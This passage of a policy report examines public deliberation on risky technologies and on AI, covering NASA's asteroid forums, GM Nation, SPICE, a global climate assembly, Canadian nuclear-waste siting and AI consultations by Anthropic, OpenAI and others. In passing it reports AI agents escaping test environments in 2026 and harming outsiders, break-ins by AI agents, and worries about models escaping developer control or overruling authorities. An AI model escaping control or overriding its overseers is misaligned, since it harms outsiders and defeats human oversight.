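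NASA had also narrowed what people could discuss. Scientists disagreed about whether the mission was worthwhile, and some NASA staff feared that the forums would create more opposition. The planners therefore focused on how to capture an asteroid and left out the reasons for doing so. Taming Complexity's *Why NASA's Asteroid Redirect Mission Failed*, a critical blog post, traces the mission's purpose to a 2012 study of asteroid capture and argues that NASA consulted people too late for them to question that purpose. This criticism seems fair, but Johnson's account contradicts the post's other claim that Option B was useless for planetary defence.

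The mission had little support in Congress and lost its funding in April 2017, according to *NASA Closing Out Asteroid Redirect Mission*. NASA never held another forum of this kind.

Asteroid impacts resemble AI catastrophe in scale and rarity, but the asteroid risk is not speculative, and almost everyone wants the same outcome. NASA could also wait, because no competitor was about to launch first. ECAST found that about five months was too short to prepare the forums, and a frontier developer can release a new model in less time than that.

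### Who turned up to GM Nation?

Britain's 2003 debate on genetically modified (GM) crops involved far more people, but the organisers had much less control over who took part. The government was deciding whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. It paid for a six-week national debate, called *GM Nation?*, on the advice of a commission that included both supporters and critics of the technology.

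Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), the debate's official evaluators, report in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* that an estimated 20,000 people attended more than 600 meetings and that the organisers received 36,553 questionnaires. Before the debate, the organisers held workshops to find out how ordinary members of the public saw the issue, so that officials and campaigners would not set all the questions. This gave participants a better start than NASA's participants had.

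Anyone could come to the meetings or fill in a questionnaire, and most of those who did were hostile to GM crops. The organisers had expected to attract people with strong views, so they also recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population, who met twice in small groups and had two weeks in between to research the subject themselves. The organisers cited these groups to argue that the wider public was not "a completely different audience with different values and attitudes" from the activists. Two critics, Campbell and Townsend, disputed this. According to Open University course material, the organisers then played down the claim and stressed that the small groups were useful for tracking how opinions changed.

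*Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compared the questionnaires with a representative survey. The evaluators concluded that the debate had exaggerated the strength of anti-GM feeling, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The debate was right about the direction of opinion, since a separate poll also found many more people against eating GM food than in favour. An open consultation on AI would probably attract campaigners and industry employees in the same way. Its organisers could learn which arguments people make, but would need a random sample to find out how many people agree with them.

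In *Conduct of the GM public debate* (TSO, 2003), a House of Commons committee called the debate "an opportunity missed". The government's reviews of the science and economics and the results of its farm-scale crop trials came out too late to inform the discussion. The committee blamed the government for allowing too little money and far too little time.

#### A promise to listen

The government had pledged to take the public's views into account along with those of its expert advisers (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*). In October 2003, the minister responsible, Margaret Beckett, told Parliament that the debate was one input among several, including the crop trials (Hansard). In March 2004, she approved one GM maize in principle, for use as animal feed.

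Critics thought the government had ignored the debate. The director of Friends of the Earth accused it of showing "two fingers to the British public", according to FoodNavigator's *UK agrees to GM crop, in principle* (2004). In *Decision on Commercial Growing of GM Maize*, Novotny (2004) argued that the approval rested entirely on the farm trials, which Novotny considered invalid. The trials had found that growing the GM maize did less damage to wildlife than growing ordinary maize.

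One of the organisers' tests of success was whether their report "could reasonably be said to have had an impact on Government". It is hard to find any impact on the main decision. The pledge obliged ministers to consider what people had said, but they could do that and still approve the crop. British farms never grew the maize commercially because its owner, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks and blamed the government's conditions.

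Shoppers may have had more influence than the public debate on GM crops. Retailers had taken a GM tomato paste off their shelves during the earlier controversy. Consumer pressure would do less to reduce catastrophic AI risk, which also threatens people who never use a model. GM companies also needed official permission before farmers could plant their crops, which gave the government time to hold a debate. Frontier AI developers can generally release a model without such permission.

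### A geoengineering test behind a stage gate

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It resembles frontier AI more than GM crops do, because one country or company could impose it on everyone and nobody has tried it at full scale.

In 2011 a group of British universities planned to test some of the equipment for a project called SPICE by pumping water through a long hose to a tethered balloon and spraying it into the air. The water could not have affected the climate, but critics feared that such research would distract governments from cutting emissions.

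SPICE's public funders had made the test conditional on a "stage gate", a checkpoint at which a panel decides whether researchers have met agreed conditions. Slides on the National Academies website show that the project had met the conditions on safety and legal compliance. The other conditions concerned wider matters, such as how the technology might eventually be used. Physics Today's *UK geoengineering project put on hold* (2011) reports that the team announced the test in mid-September 2011 and that its advisers postponed it later that month to allow more public discussion.

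At the funders' request, Parkhill and Pidgeon held workshops for the stage gate with about thirty members of the public. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) reports that almost all the participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with using the technology on the climate. They could evidently accept the research without accepting its purpose, which a single yes-or-no question would not have shown.

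The test never took place. Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the team, told Physics World that the team was tired of waiting for the funder's permission. The researchers could not go ahead without it because, he said, "It's their money." Cressey's *Canceled* also describes a dispute over a patent application for some of the technology. Hunt was one of the applicants. One commentator quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' reactions for journalists, thought the uncleared stage gate was reason enough on its own to postpone the test.

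Public deliberation did not stop SPICE, since most of the people who deliberated would have allowed it. The stage gate mattered because the funder could withhold the money until the researchers had dealt with the wider questions. But the same arrangement can delay a harmless experiment that the public supports, and in this case it probably did.

Private funding does not always remove such checks. SCoPEx, a later American project, had private money but relied on the Swedish Space Corporation to launch its balloon. The corporation cancelled the first flight after environmentalists, scientists and Indigenous groups objected, although that flight would have released no particles. UC Davis School of Law's *Even Research Into Tinkering With the Sky to Fight Climate Change* reports that the project's researchers supported a pause for public engagement. By contrast, in 2022 the American start-up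 Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without consulting anyone, and Mexico later announced a ban.

Frontier AI companies have private money too, and they own much of what they need for a test. The distinction between research and use is also less clear for AI. The SPICE team could test a hose without cooling the planet, but an AI company has to build a dangerous capability to measure it. The AI agents that escaped from test environments in 2026 harmed outsiders before anyone had decided to release them.

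### Trying to represent the whole world

A few projects have tried to consult people in many countries at once. The longest-running is World Wide Views, which the Danish Board of Technology began in 2009. Groups of citizens in each country receive the same information, discuss it, and answer the same multiple-choice questions. About 4,000 people in 38 countries took part in the first round, on climate change, and about 10,000 in 76 countries joined another in 2015. The common format makes national results easy to compare, but participants can do little to change the questions.

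The 2021 Global Assembly involved far fewer people but gave them much more time. According to the evaluation by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, organisers chose 100 people by lot from around the world. Participants spent 68 hours online over eleven weeks, discussing how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". Ninety-eight people took part, according to the Global Assembly's published plans. The group matched the world's population by age, gender, ethnicity and income.

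Each of the 100 members stood for almost 80 million people. A group that size can include people whom international meetings rarely hear from, such as low-paid workers in India and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but it is too small to give every country a member. A minority that makes up half a percent of humanity could easily have had no member.

A committee of the organisers' advisers, not the members, chose the question, according to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*. The committee also prepared the information booklet. On climate, it could draw on decades of published scientific assessments. A booklet on AI catastrophe would have to explain why specialists' estimates differ so widely, and its writers could influence the result by giving one side more space.

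The Global Assembly was meant to influence COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow. Members presented a declaration there on 1 November 2021, as Bürgerrat's *Global Assembly demands climate action* reports, but they went on deliberating until 18 December. Governments had already prepared their negotiating positions by then, and none had a duty to answer the declaration. The declaration called on them to uphold the Paris climate agreement, which they had already signed. There is little sign that it changed what they agreed at the summit.

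Mellier and Wilson (2023), two of the assembly's initiators, argue for making it permanent in *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*. A permanent assembly could finish its work before a summit began, but it would still need somebody to respond to it. Getting a response might in one respect be easier for AI, where a handful of companies and governments make most of the important decisions, than for climate change, where nearly 200 countries have to agree. But those companies have no joint annual meeting where an assembly could present its case, and people in most of the world have no vote in the countries that regulate them.

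### Canada's search for a willing host

Canada has gone further and asked for consent. In 1998 a federal panel found that a plan to bury spent nuclear fuel deep in rock was technically sound as a concept but lacked broad public support, and the government did not go ahead. Under a 2002 law, the nuclear companies set up the Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which spent three years consulting Canadians about what to do with the fuel before recommending burial in stages.

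In 2010 the organisation invited communities to volunteer as hosts. Twenty-two did, and each could withdraw during the years of study that followed. In November 2024 the organisation chose a site in north-western Ontario, after the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both agreed to continue. Regulators still have to approve the project.

This is delegated power on Arnstein's ladder, at least for the choice of site. Ignace also negotiated substantial payments, so its agreement does not show that residents would have accepted the risk without payment. The waste will still be dangerous in a thousand years, and the people who will live there then had no say.

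Canada could take fourteen years over the choice because spent fuel can stay in storage in the meantime. AI would keep advancing during a delay because other developers would continue their work. Consent also worked in Canada because the repository would be in one place, so a community that refused it would not have to live beside it, whereas no community can opt out of an AI catastrophe.

### Timing and the duty to respond

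| Case | What participants could still change | Who had to respond | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA forums | The choice between two designs | Nobody | NASA chose the design they preferred |
| GM Nation | Whether farmers could grow GM crops | Ministers, who had promised to consider the results | Ministers approved one maize |
| SPICE | Whether the test went ahead | The funder, before it released the money | The team cancelled the test |
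| Global Assembly | Very little by the time of the summit | Nobody | No clear change to the agreement |
| Canadian nuclear waste | Whether a community became the host | The waste organisation, which needed consent | Two communities agreed to continue |

Consulting people early does not guarantee them influence. The GM debate took place before any commercial planting, and ministers still gave more weight to the farm trials. Early consultation also gives people less evidence to discuss. In 1980 David Collingridge described the dilemma that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects and hard to change by the time they are known. The GM organisers could have waited a few months for the trial results, but nobody can say when comparable evidence about AI catastrophe will arrive, and it might come from a disaster.

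A duty to respond can be fairly modest. If ministers had had to answer the main findings of GM Nation one by one, they could still have approved the maize, but people would have known which concerns they rejected and why. The power to withhold money or consent is much stronger. Two outside bodies had it, the British funder and the Canadian communities, and each could stop the project without persuading the people running it. Privately funded AI developers rarely face a comparable check, unless a regulator, an investor or a supplier of computing power provides one.

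When agencies have no duty to consult the public, consultation depends on individual enthusiasts. Kessler attributes the NASA forums to an unusual combination of a budget, support from senior managers and a mandate to try new methods. According to Farooque, other US science agencies have since sponsored larger forums but have not used them to make decisions about their programmes.

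## What have public deliberations on AI risk found, and what did they change?

Since 2023, companies and research groups have asked thousands of people what they want from AI. Most participants judged how a chatbot should answer or ranked their worries, and in two cases a company then changed the written rules for its models. Loss of control came up in several exercises, usually as one worry on a long list. None of the exercises described here let participants set a capability threshold or decide whether a company should release a model.

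### Rules for a model's behaviour

In the 2023 Collective Constitutional AI exercise, about 1,000 American adults voted on principles for a model, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. A "constitution" here is a written list of principles. During training, an AI judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and the model learns to prefer that kind of answer.

Anthropic ran the exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology. They recruited a sample that resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people each other's statements and groups those who vote alike. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, then turned the ones with broad support into principles for a public constitution.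 Roughly half of its content overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but it emphasised objectivity and the needs of people with disabilities more.

In 2024, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues compared a model trained on the public constitution with a similar one trained on Anthropic's. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested, which included age and disability, and did about as well on language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer. This is decent evidence that public principles need not make a model worse, but weaker evidence that participants got what they wanted, because they voted on the principles before they could see how a model would apply them.

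Anthropic later added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, released in March 2024, and credited this exercise. The change is small, but outsiders can trace it from the vote to the models.

OpenAI has concentrated on its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. It first ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people to prepare for much broader input, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The main results are in *Collective alignment* (2025), for which the company recruited about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained their rankings.

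OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and compared its rankings with the participants'. Participants did not review the Spec itself. On average, they agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

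The 80% figure depends on how the reasoning model interpreted the Spec, which is often vague. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model had already been trained on data about human preferences. The model may therefore have agreed with people partly because of that training, regardless of what the Spec required.

Researchers and an automated system then looked for changes to the Spec that would bring it closer to participants' preferences. The researchers sometimes noticed things the system missed, for example that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI staff reviewed the proposals against the company's safety policy, its product plans and what the model could reliably do. The company adopted some changes for the next version of the Spec, postponed others, and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not ask participants whether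 the final proposals matched what they had meant.

OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, especially those that apply across its whole platform. Public input therefore counted least for the strictest rules. The company had a fair reason for caution, since participants had judged each answer separately. They had not weighed, say, looser rules on erotica against children's safety, because OpenAI had not asked them to.

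OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as one way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. That is a lot to expect from a process in which company staff choose the examples and decide which changes to adopt.

Other companies have started to consult people about AI agents. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has convened a forum with Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and others to bring thousands of people into structured discussions. The discussions cover how agents should act, what limits they should observe, and how to balance convenience, privacy and control. These questions are useful to a company designing a shopping assistant, but they too concern how a product behaves.

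### Which risks people put first

An earlier exercise dealt with risk more directly. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked a demographically representative sample of 1,000 Americans which AI risks they most wanted companies to measure and reduce. An organisation called One Project supported the work. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", which required it to join a discussion with participants and respond to the findings, but not to act on them.

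For the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants chose between pairs of statements about what they might want to ensure in "making AI safe for the public", and could add their own. The organisers ranked the statements by how often each one won. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, but participants wrote all of the top five. The top statement was that people should fully understand AI systems and avoid relying too much on something they don't understand. Sufficient regulation came second, and getting rid of regulation came last.

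The organisers had wanted a list of risks to test for, but people cared more about who would be in charge. When the organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, oversight, understanding and governance ranked above every specific risk. "Advanced AI", which covered systems taking over or developing survival instincts, ranked sixth overall and third among the specific risks, behind misuse and poor or untruthful performance. Weapons had no category of their own and were included under misuse, along with scams, surveillance and disinformation.

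The format favors statements that nearly everyone can support, so this ranking does not show that people considered a takeover unlikely or unimportant. Few people would vote against sufficient regulation, but to worry about a statement on survival instincts, they must first accept a disputed idea.

The organisers also removed some statements because they could not act on them, including one that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". That makes sense for a list of tests, but it meant participants could vote on how to make AI safe and not on whether companies should build it.

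Six participants then met OpenAI. One feared that AI would become better than people at every decision, that governments would come to rely on it, and that people would "lose control over our life". This participant was describing people gradually handing control to AI, whereas specialists who worry about loss of control often imagine a model escaping from its developer.

OpenAI agreed in its reply that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and clearer explanation. Otherwise it mostly listed things it was already doing, such as paying ten outside teams to experiment with democratic input, and it named no decision that the exercise had changed. The organisers had told recruits that the process would inform decision-making at leading AI labs, and by that standard the result was disappointing.

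#### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, now runs Global Dialogues, a series of online discussions with people in about 70 countries. It chooses participants by stratified sampling and uses AI to help facilitate and translate. Its funders in 2025 included Google's charitable arm, the Omidyar Network and the Future of Life Institute, and its partners included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft Research. The non-profit's *Democracy and AI* reports more than 10,000 participants in six dialogues that year, while its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports more than 6,000 in seven rounds.

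The topics were mostly trust, work, companionship and children. About 55% of people trusted AI chatbots, but about 34% trusted the companies that make them. The finding most relevant to loss of control is that 28% thought AI should overrule existing rules or authorities when it determines that this would lead to a better outcome. That is a large minority, though people might answer differently about a real system that ignored a court order.

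According to one summary, 58% of people agree that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives. According to the other, 58% trust chatbots more than elected representatives. If both figures come from the same question, one of the summaries is misleading, because someone can trust a chatbot's answers without wanting it to govern.

The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. It also turns public priorities into tests that companies can run on their models. In one case, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 107 criteria for judging political bias. The organisation says such tests influenced safety decisions and release planning in 2025, but it names no model that a company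 changed or held back because of them. These claims may well be true, but without an example it is hard to tell whether the findings changed anyone's mind.

#### A citizens' assembly in Switzerland

The citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland gave people much more time, and no AI company paid for it. The AI Center at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva and shared the cost with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the 734 people who completed the questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend. A weighted draw then selected 40 people, who met for four days in November 2025.

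In the survey, 81% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as cyberattacks, 63% about AI systems becoming too powerful or uncontrollable, and half about biased decisions. Asked to choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, respondents mostly chose privacy. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21% of choices, about the same as ethics and transparency.

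The 40 members summed up their view of AI as "good servant, bad master" and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, an independent audit body and a task force on cybercrime. None of the proposals deals with weapons or with limits on what companies may develop. But in the preamble, the members say that AI is developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and ask for limits on AI systems making decisions autonomously.

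The assembly's members chose its main issues by discussion and vote, so nobody removed catastrophic risk from the agenda outright. But the first day's expert session covered topics from the history of AI to Swiss AI projects, and people are less likely to write proposals on a subject that no speaker has explained. It was also reasonable for a Swiss assembly to concentrate on what Swiss authorities can do, since the leading developers are elsewhere.

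A professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the main introduction to AI, and the assembly later recommended lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as a possible recipient. The choice of speaker may have influenced this recommendation. However, members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they evidently did not feel steered, and they might have reached the same view with another speaker.

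No authority had agreed to answer the proposals. The EPFL AI Center says it will publicise them and explore how they might contribute to future debates. Its report names no decision that the proposals have changed.

### How close did participants come to decisions about danger?

A public constitution can set rules for a model's behaviour, but it does not settle how much danger the company should accept. For example, if people tell a company that its model should refuse to help anyone make a biological weapon, the company still has to decide how often the refusal may fail, and what to do if thieves could steal the model and remove its safeguards.

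*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept to get it, because members can take their time and don't normally have to diagnose an urgent technical problem. The argument seems right, but the exercises so far have mostly asked people about other things. SaferAI also found that no company had documented how it chose its risk tolerance.

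For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which participants answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers and then reconsider their own. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. A catastrophic outcome could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, though the financial threshold is much lower. Weapons, cyberattacks and false information were among the experts' main concerns. The Swiss respondents also worried most about cyberattacks and disinformation, but their survey did not ask about weapons. The experts thought that the public was broadly vulnerable, while responsibility lay mainly with developers and those who govern them. This division is a reason to ask the public how much risk is acceptable.

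Google DeepMind researchers have tested one way to involve more people in such questions. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 people to help divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. On privacy, for example, the options included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each person tried three formats:

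- joining a discussion themselves, alongside four AI agents that played other people
- giving an interview to an AI agent, which then represented them in a discussion with other agents
- giving an interview to a single AI, which wrote the budget alone

Most people preferred to take part themselves, and liked the single AI least. Having an agent represent them closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between those two formats and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But none of the three formats included other human participants, so the experiment cannot show how they compare with people talking to each other.

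The researchers also tried the method on the topic of AI swarms (large groups of agents working together), which they chose because of the recent break-ins by AI agents. The discussions produced some sensible ideas, such as requiring human approval for high-stakes actions. But language models played all the people the agents represented, and they agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. In later tests with simulated people, agents had more influence when told to write longer messages or cooperate less. If companies adopted this method, people who knew how to instruct an agent would probably have more say than those who did not.

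Some campaigners have discussed catastrophic risk without any company involved. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the last of five weekly sessions on AI held by a peace group, Project Save the World. Its members signed up for the sessions and did some reading beforehand, so the transcript can show how interested people argue about AI, but not what a cross-section of the public would conclude.

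| Exercise | Closest that participants came to judging danger | Change that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | Ranking "advanced AI" against other concerns | OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed better tests, but named no changed decision |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Voting on principles for a model's answers | Anthropic added a principle on disability rights |
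| OpenAI, 2025 | Ranking answers to sensitive requests | OpenAI adopted some changes to its Model Spec |
| Collective Intelligence Project, Global Dialogues, 2025 | Saying whether AI should ever override authorities | The organisers report influence but name no decision |
| EPFL AI Center, 2025 | Asking for limits on autonomous decisions by AI | None named |
| Anthis and colleagues, 2026 | Dividing a budget among safety priorities | None, as this was a research experiment |

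The budget exercise comes closest to a real trade-off, since more money for one priority meant less for another. But people can divide a safety budget without saying whether a company that has spent the money should release a model that is still dangerous.

### What changes people's minds?

Surveys record what people think before they have had much reason to consider a subject. Deliberation is supposed to improve on this by giving them information and arguments, but people new to a subject can also be easy to persuade.

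In March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physics teacher, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

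People estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment by choosing from seven ranges. The average estimate rose by only about 6 percentage points, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the effect because the median answer moved up by only one range.

The change was concentrated among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. They also became much more confident in their answers. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

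This audience was not typical, since 93% already agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Participants were also told to assume, when answering, that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. There was no comparison group, and the speaker whose arguments the study tested was one of its two authors. The results still suggest that an hour with a persuasive speaker can shift newcomers' views a fair amount and make them more confident in an estimate that specialists still dispute.

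In Switzerland, by contrast, members reported a more favourable view of AI after four days. The two groups differed in many respects, so comparing them cannot show which speakers or materials made the difference. Neither shift should be taken as what the public thinks once it is properly informed. For an assembly on catastrophic risk, choosing the first speaker might matter almost as much as choosing the members.

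People also need information about decisions they do not normally see. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios about a fictional chatbot, including one where it suggests a recipe containing nuts for a guest with a nut allergy. Participants widely recognised failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that begin earlier, when a developer collects data or decides how to release a system.

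If people rarely think about the decision to release a model, a quick survey on release decisions will mostly collect complaints about the model's answers. But people named a wide range of risks when Li and colleagues gave them a concrete situation, so scenarios seem a better starting point for consultations than asking people how worried they are about AI. The study's scenarios concerned everyday use, and nobody knows whether the approach would work as well for a pandemic or a model that escapes its developer's control.

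### Why companies find participation hard

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) is the best account of public participation from inside AI companies. The researchers, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, interviewed nine people at AI companies and three outside specialists between September 2022 and January 2023. Most interviewees were already interested in public participation, but they could say more about methods they had heard of than about methods their employers used. When companies consulted outsiders, they usually chose subject experts.

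Part of the problem was a lack of money, time, and staff who had worked with community groups. It was often unclear who was responsible for the work, and companies did not reward it. One interviewee wanted to do more but thought that making language models truthful would take priority. Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned, since doing so might help competitors or attract criticism.

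General-purpose models made all this harder. One interviewee had brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general, but the discussion lacked focus and the company did not think it had been useful. The interviewee suggested starting from a specific technology instead, and Suresh and colleagues later argued much the same. The lack of a specific use may matter less for release decisions, though, because "should the company release this model, given these test results?" is a fairly specific question.

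Most interviewees thought regulation could give companies a reason to involve the public. Two cited medical devices in the United States, where the regulator expects companies to involve patients. One warned that companies would look for ways around any such rule.

The twelve interviews cannot represent the whole industry, and they predate the larger exercises at OpenAI and Anthropic. Those exercises show that a company can recruit a thousand people and publish the results, so cost is a weaker excuse than it was in 2022, at least for the largest developers. The finding that participation gave people no decision-making power has held up best.

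### Do companies borrow legitimacy from the public?

Critics of company consultations call them "participation washing". They argue that a company uses participants to gain a reputation for listening, gives them little or nothing in return, and keeps every important decision for itself. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues had been told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person described how a team could talk to a few Black people, hear that a product was fine, and count that as proof of fairness.

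In its post on collective alignment, OpenAI calls legitimacy a key goal and concedes that a process with many automated parts may not provide enough of it. The goal is reasonable, since anyone who makes rules for other people should want those people to accept them. But it is a problem when a company claims public support for something people never had a chance to reject.

People who run these projects have a reasonable reply. Most of those interviewed felt a strong responsibility to avoid token exercises, and some had themselves raised the danger of participation washing. They blamed budgets and business priorities for the results. Modest consultations can also lead to real improvements, as the disability principle shows. Refusing to take part would leave the decisions to company staff alone. OpenAI has also published its participants' responses, so outsiders can check its conclusions.

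Good publicity may also help companies less than critics assume. One interviewee said that five years of bad headlines had not affected the industry's share prices or revenue. If so, a flattering consultation might not raise them much either. But a company may care more about regulators than about investors, and a record of public consultation could help it argue against stricter rules.

The critics' charge of borrowed legitimacy is partly right about OpenAI's exercise. The company did change some rules in response, so the exercise was more than a publicity stunt. But OpenAI wrote in its opening summary that people "largely agree with the Spec", when participants had not read the Spec and had only ranked sample answers that OpenAI selected. They also had no say on the company's risk limits or on which models it releases, so anyone who cited the 80% figure as public support for those decisions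 would be doing what the critics describe.

Independent organisers avoid this problem but may have nobody to act on what they find. OpenAI could change its own rules after hearing from 1,000 people. The Swiss assembly had more time, more freedom to choose its subjects and no company to please, but it could only hope that its proposals would be "well received".

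## How could public participation be built into decisions about frontier AI?

The most practical design would probably have a representative group of the public recommend how much risk is acceptable, experts measure whether a model stays within that limit, and a regulator with the power to block the model make the final decision. No government seems to have set this up for frontier AI. Most published proposals would instead give the public a say on the pace of development or on general principles, or a hearing at the United Nations. They are much clearer about how to consult people than about who would have to act on the results.

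### An assembly on the pace of development

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower improvement of AI models and promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argue that this agreement will not stop the AI race because each company fears its rivals, and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. They call for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

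The argument depends on what kind of race this is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the others do. Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Every hunter prefers the stag and leaves for a hare only after losing faith that the others will stay.

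A small drop in a company's confidence that its rivals will slow down can be enough to make it race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five companies gains 10 if they all slow down, 6 if it races, whatever the others do, and nothing if it slows down while another races. A company should then slow down only if it thinks the chance that all four rivals will do the same is above 60%. If it thinks each rival is 90% likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all four will is about 66%, so it slows down. At 85% each, the chance is about 52%, so it races.

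Small doubts about rivals can restart a race that nobody wants, and better information could prevent that. Landemore says this requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The promised evaluators could do the verifying, but companies would hire them and write the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government would have little reason to trust the result.

But if racing while everyone else slows down is worth 12, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and a company would race even if it were certain that the others would not. Landemore and Tang assume that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone. An official who thinks catastrophe very unlikely would reject this assumption, and specialists disagree enough about the risk that the official could find respected ones who share that view.

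It is also unclear why Beijing or Washington would believe an assembly, since its members would still rely on evaluators to learn what was happening inside a company. The assembly could probably contribute more by writing the thresholds, because then neither side in the race would have written them.

### Consulting people through their chatbots

A month earlier, in August, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had set out a faster plan in three tiers. It starts from the worry that there may not be time for a global assembly. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already argued for choosing ordinary people by lot to govern AI.

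In the first tier, companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution within months. In the second tier, people would discuss and revise the draft together online, with AI facilitators. The third tier would consist of local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a final global assembly convened by the UN. The global assembly could ratify, change or replace the earlier text.

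The technology for the first tier largely exists. Landemore reports that in 2025 an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 users of Anthropic's Claude, in 159 countries and 70 languages, within a week. The second tier has a precedent from 2022, when Meta brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online discussions. Both exercises covered easier topics than catastrophic risk. Anthropic asked people how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for, and Meta's participants discussed harassment in virtual reality.

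A very large consultation can still be badly unrepresentative. Suppose a billion people use the chatbots and 70% of them want faster releases, while only 40% of the other seven billion do. A survey of every user would report 70% support when the true global figure was 44%. About 2.2 billion people are offline, and a disproportionate number of them are women, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The leading American chatbots are officially unavailable in mainland China, so a consultation through them would largely miss people there, even though China is one of the two countries whose race the consultation was meant to slow.

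The models that summarise the answers have biases too. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' responses often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed. Landemore proposes publishing results by region, having several models debate the draft and recording their disagreements, and letting people correct the draft in the later tiers. The last proposal is the most convincing, because a handful of companies would control all the models.

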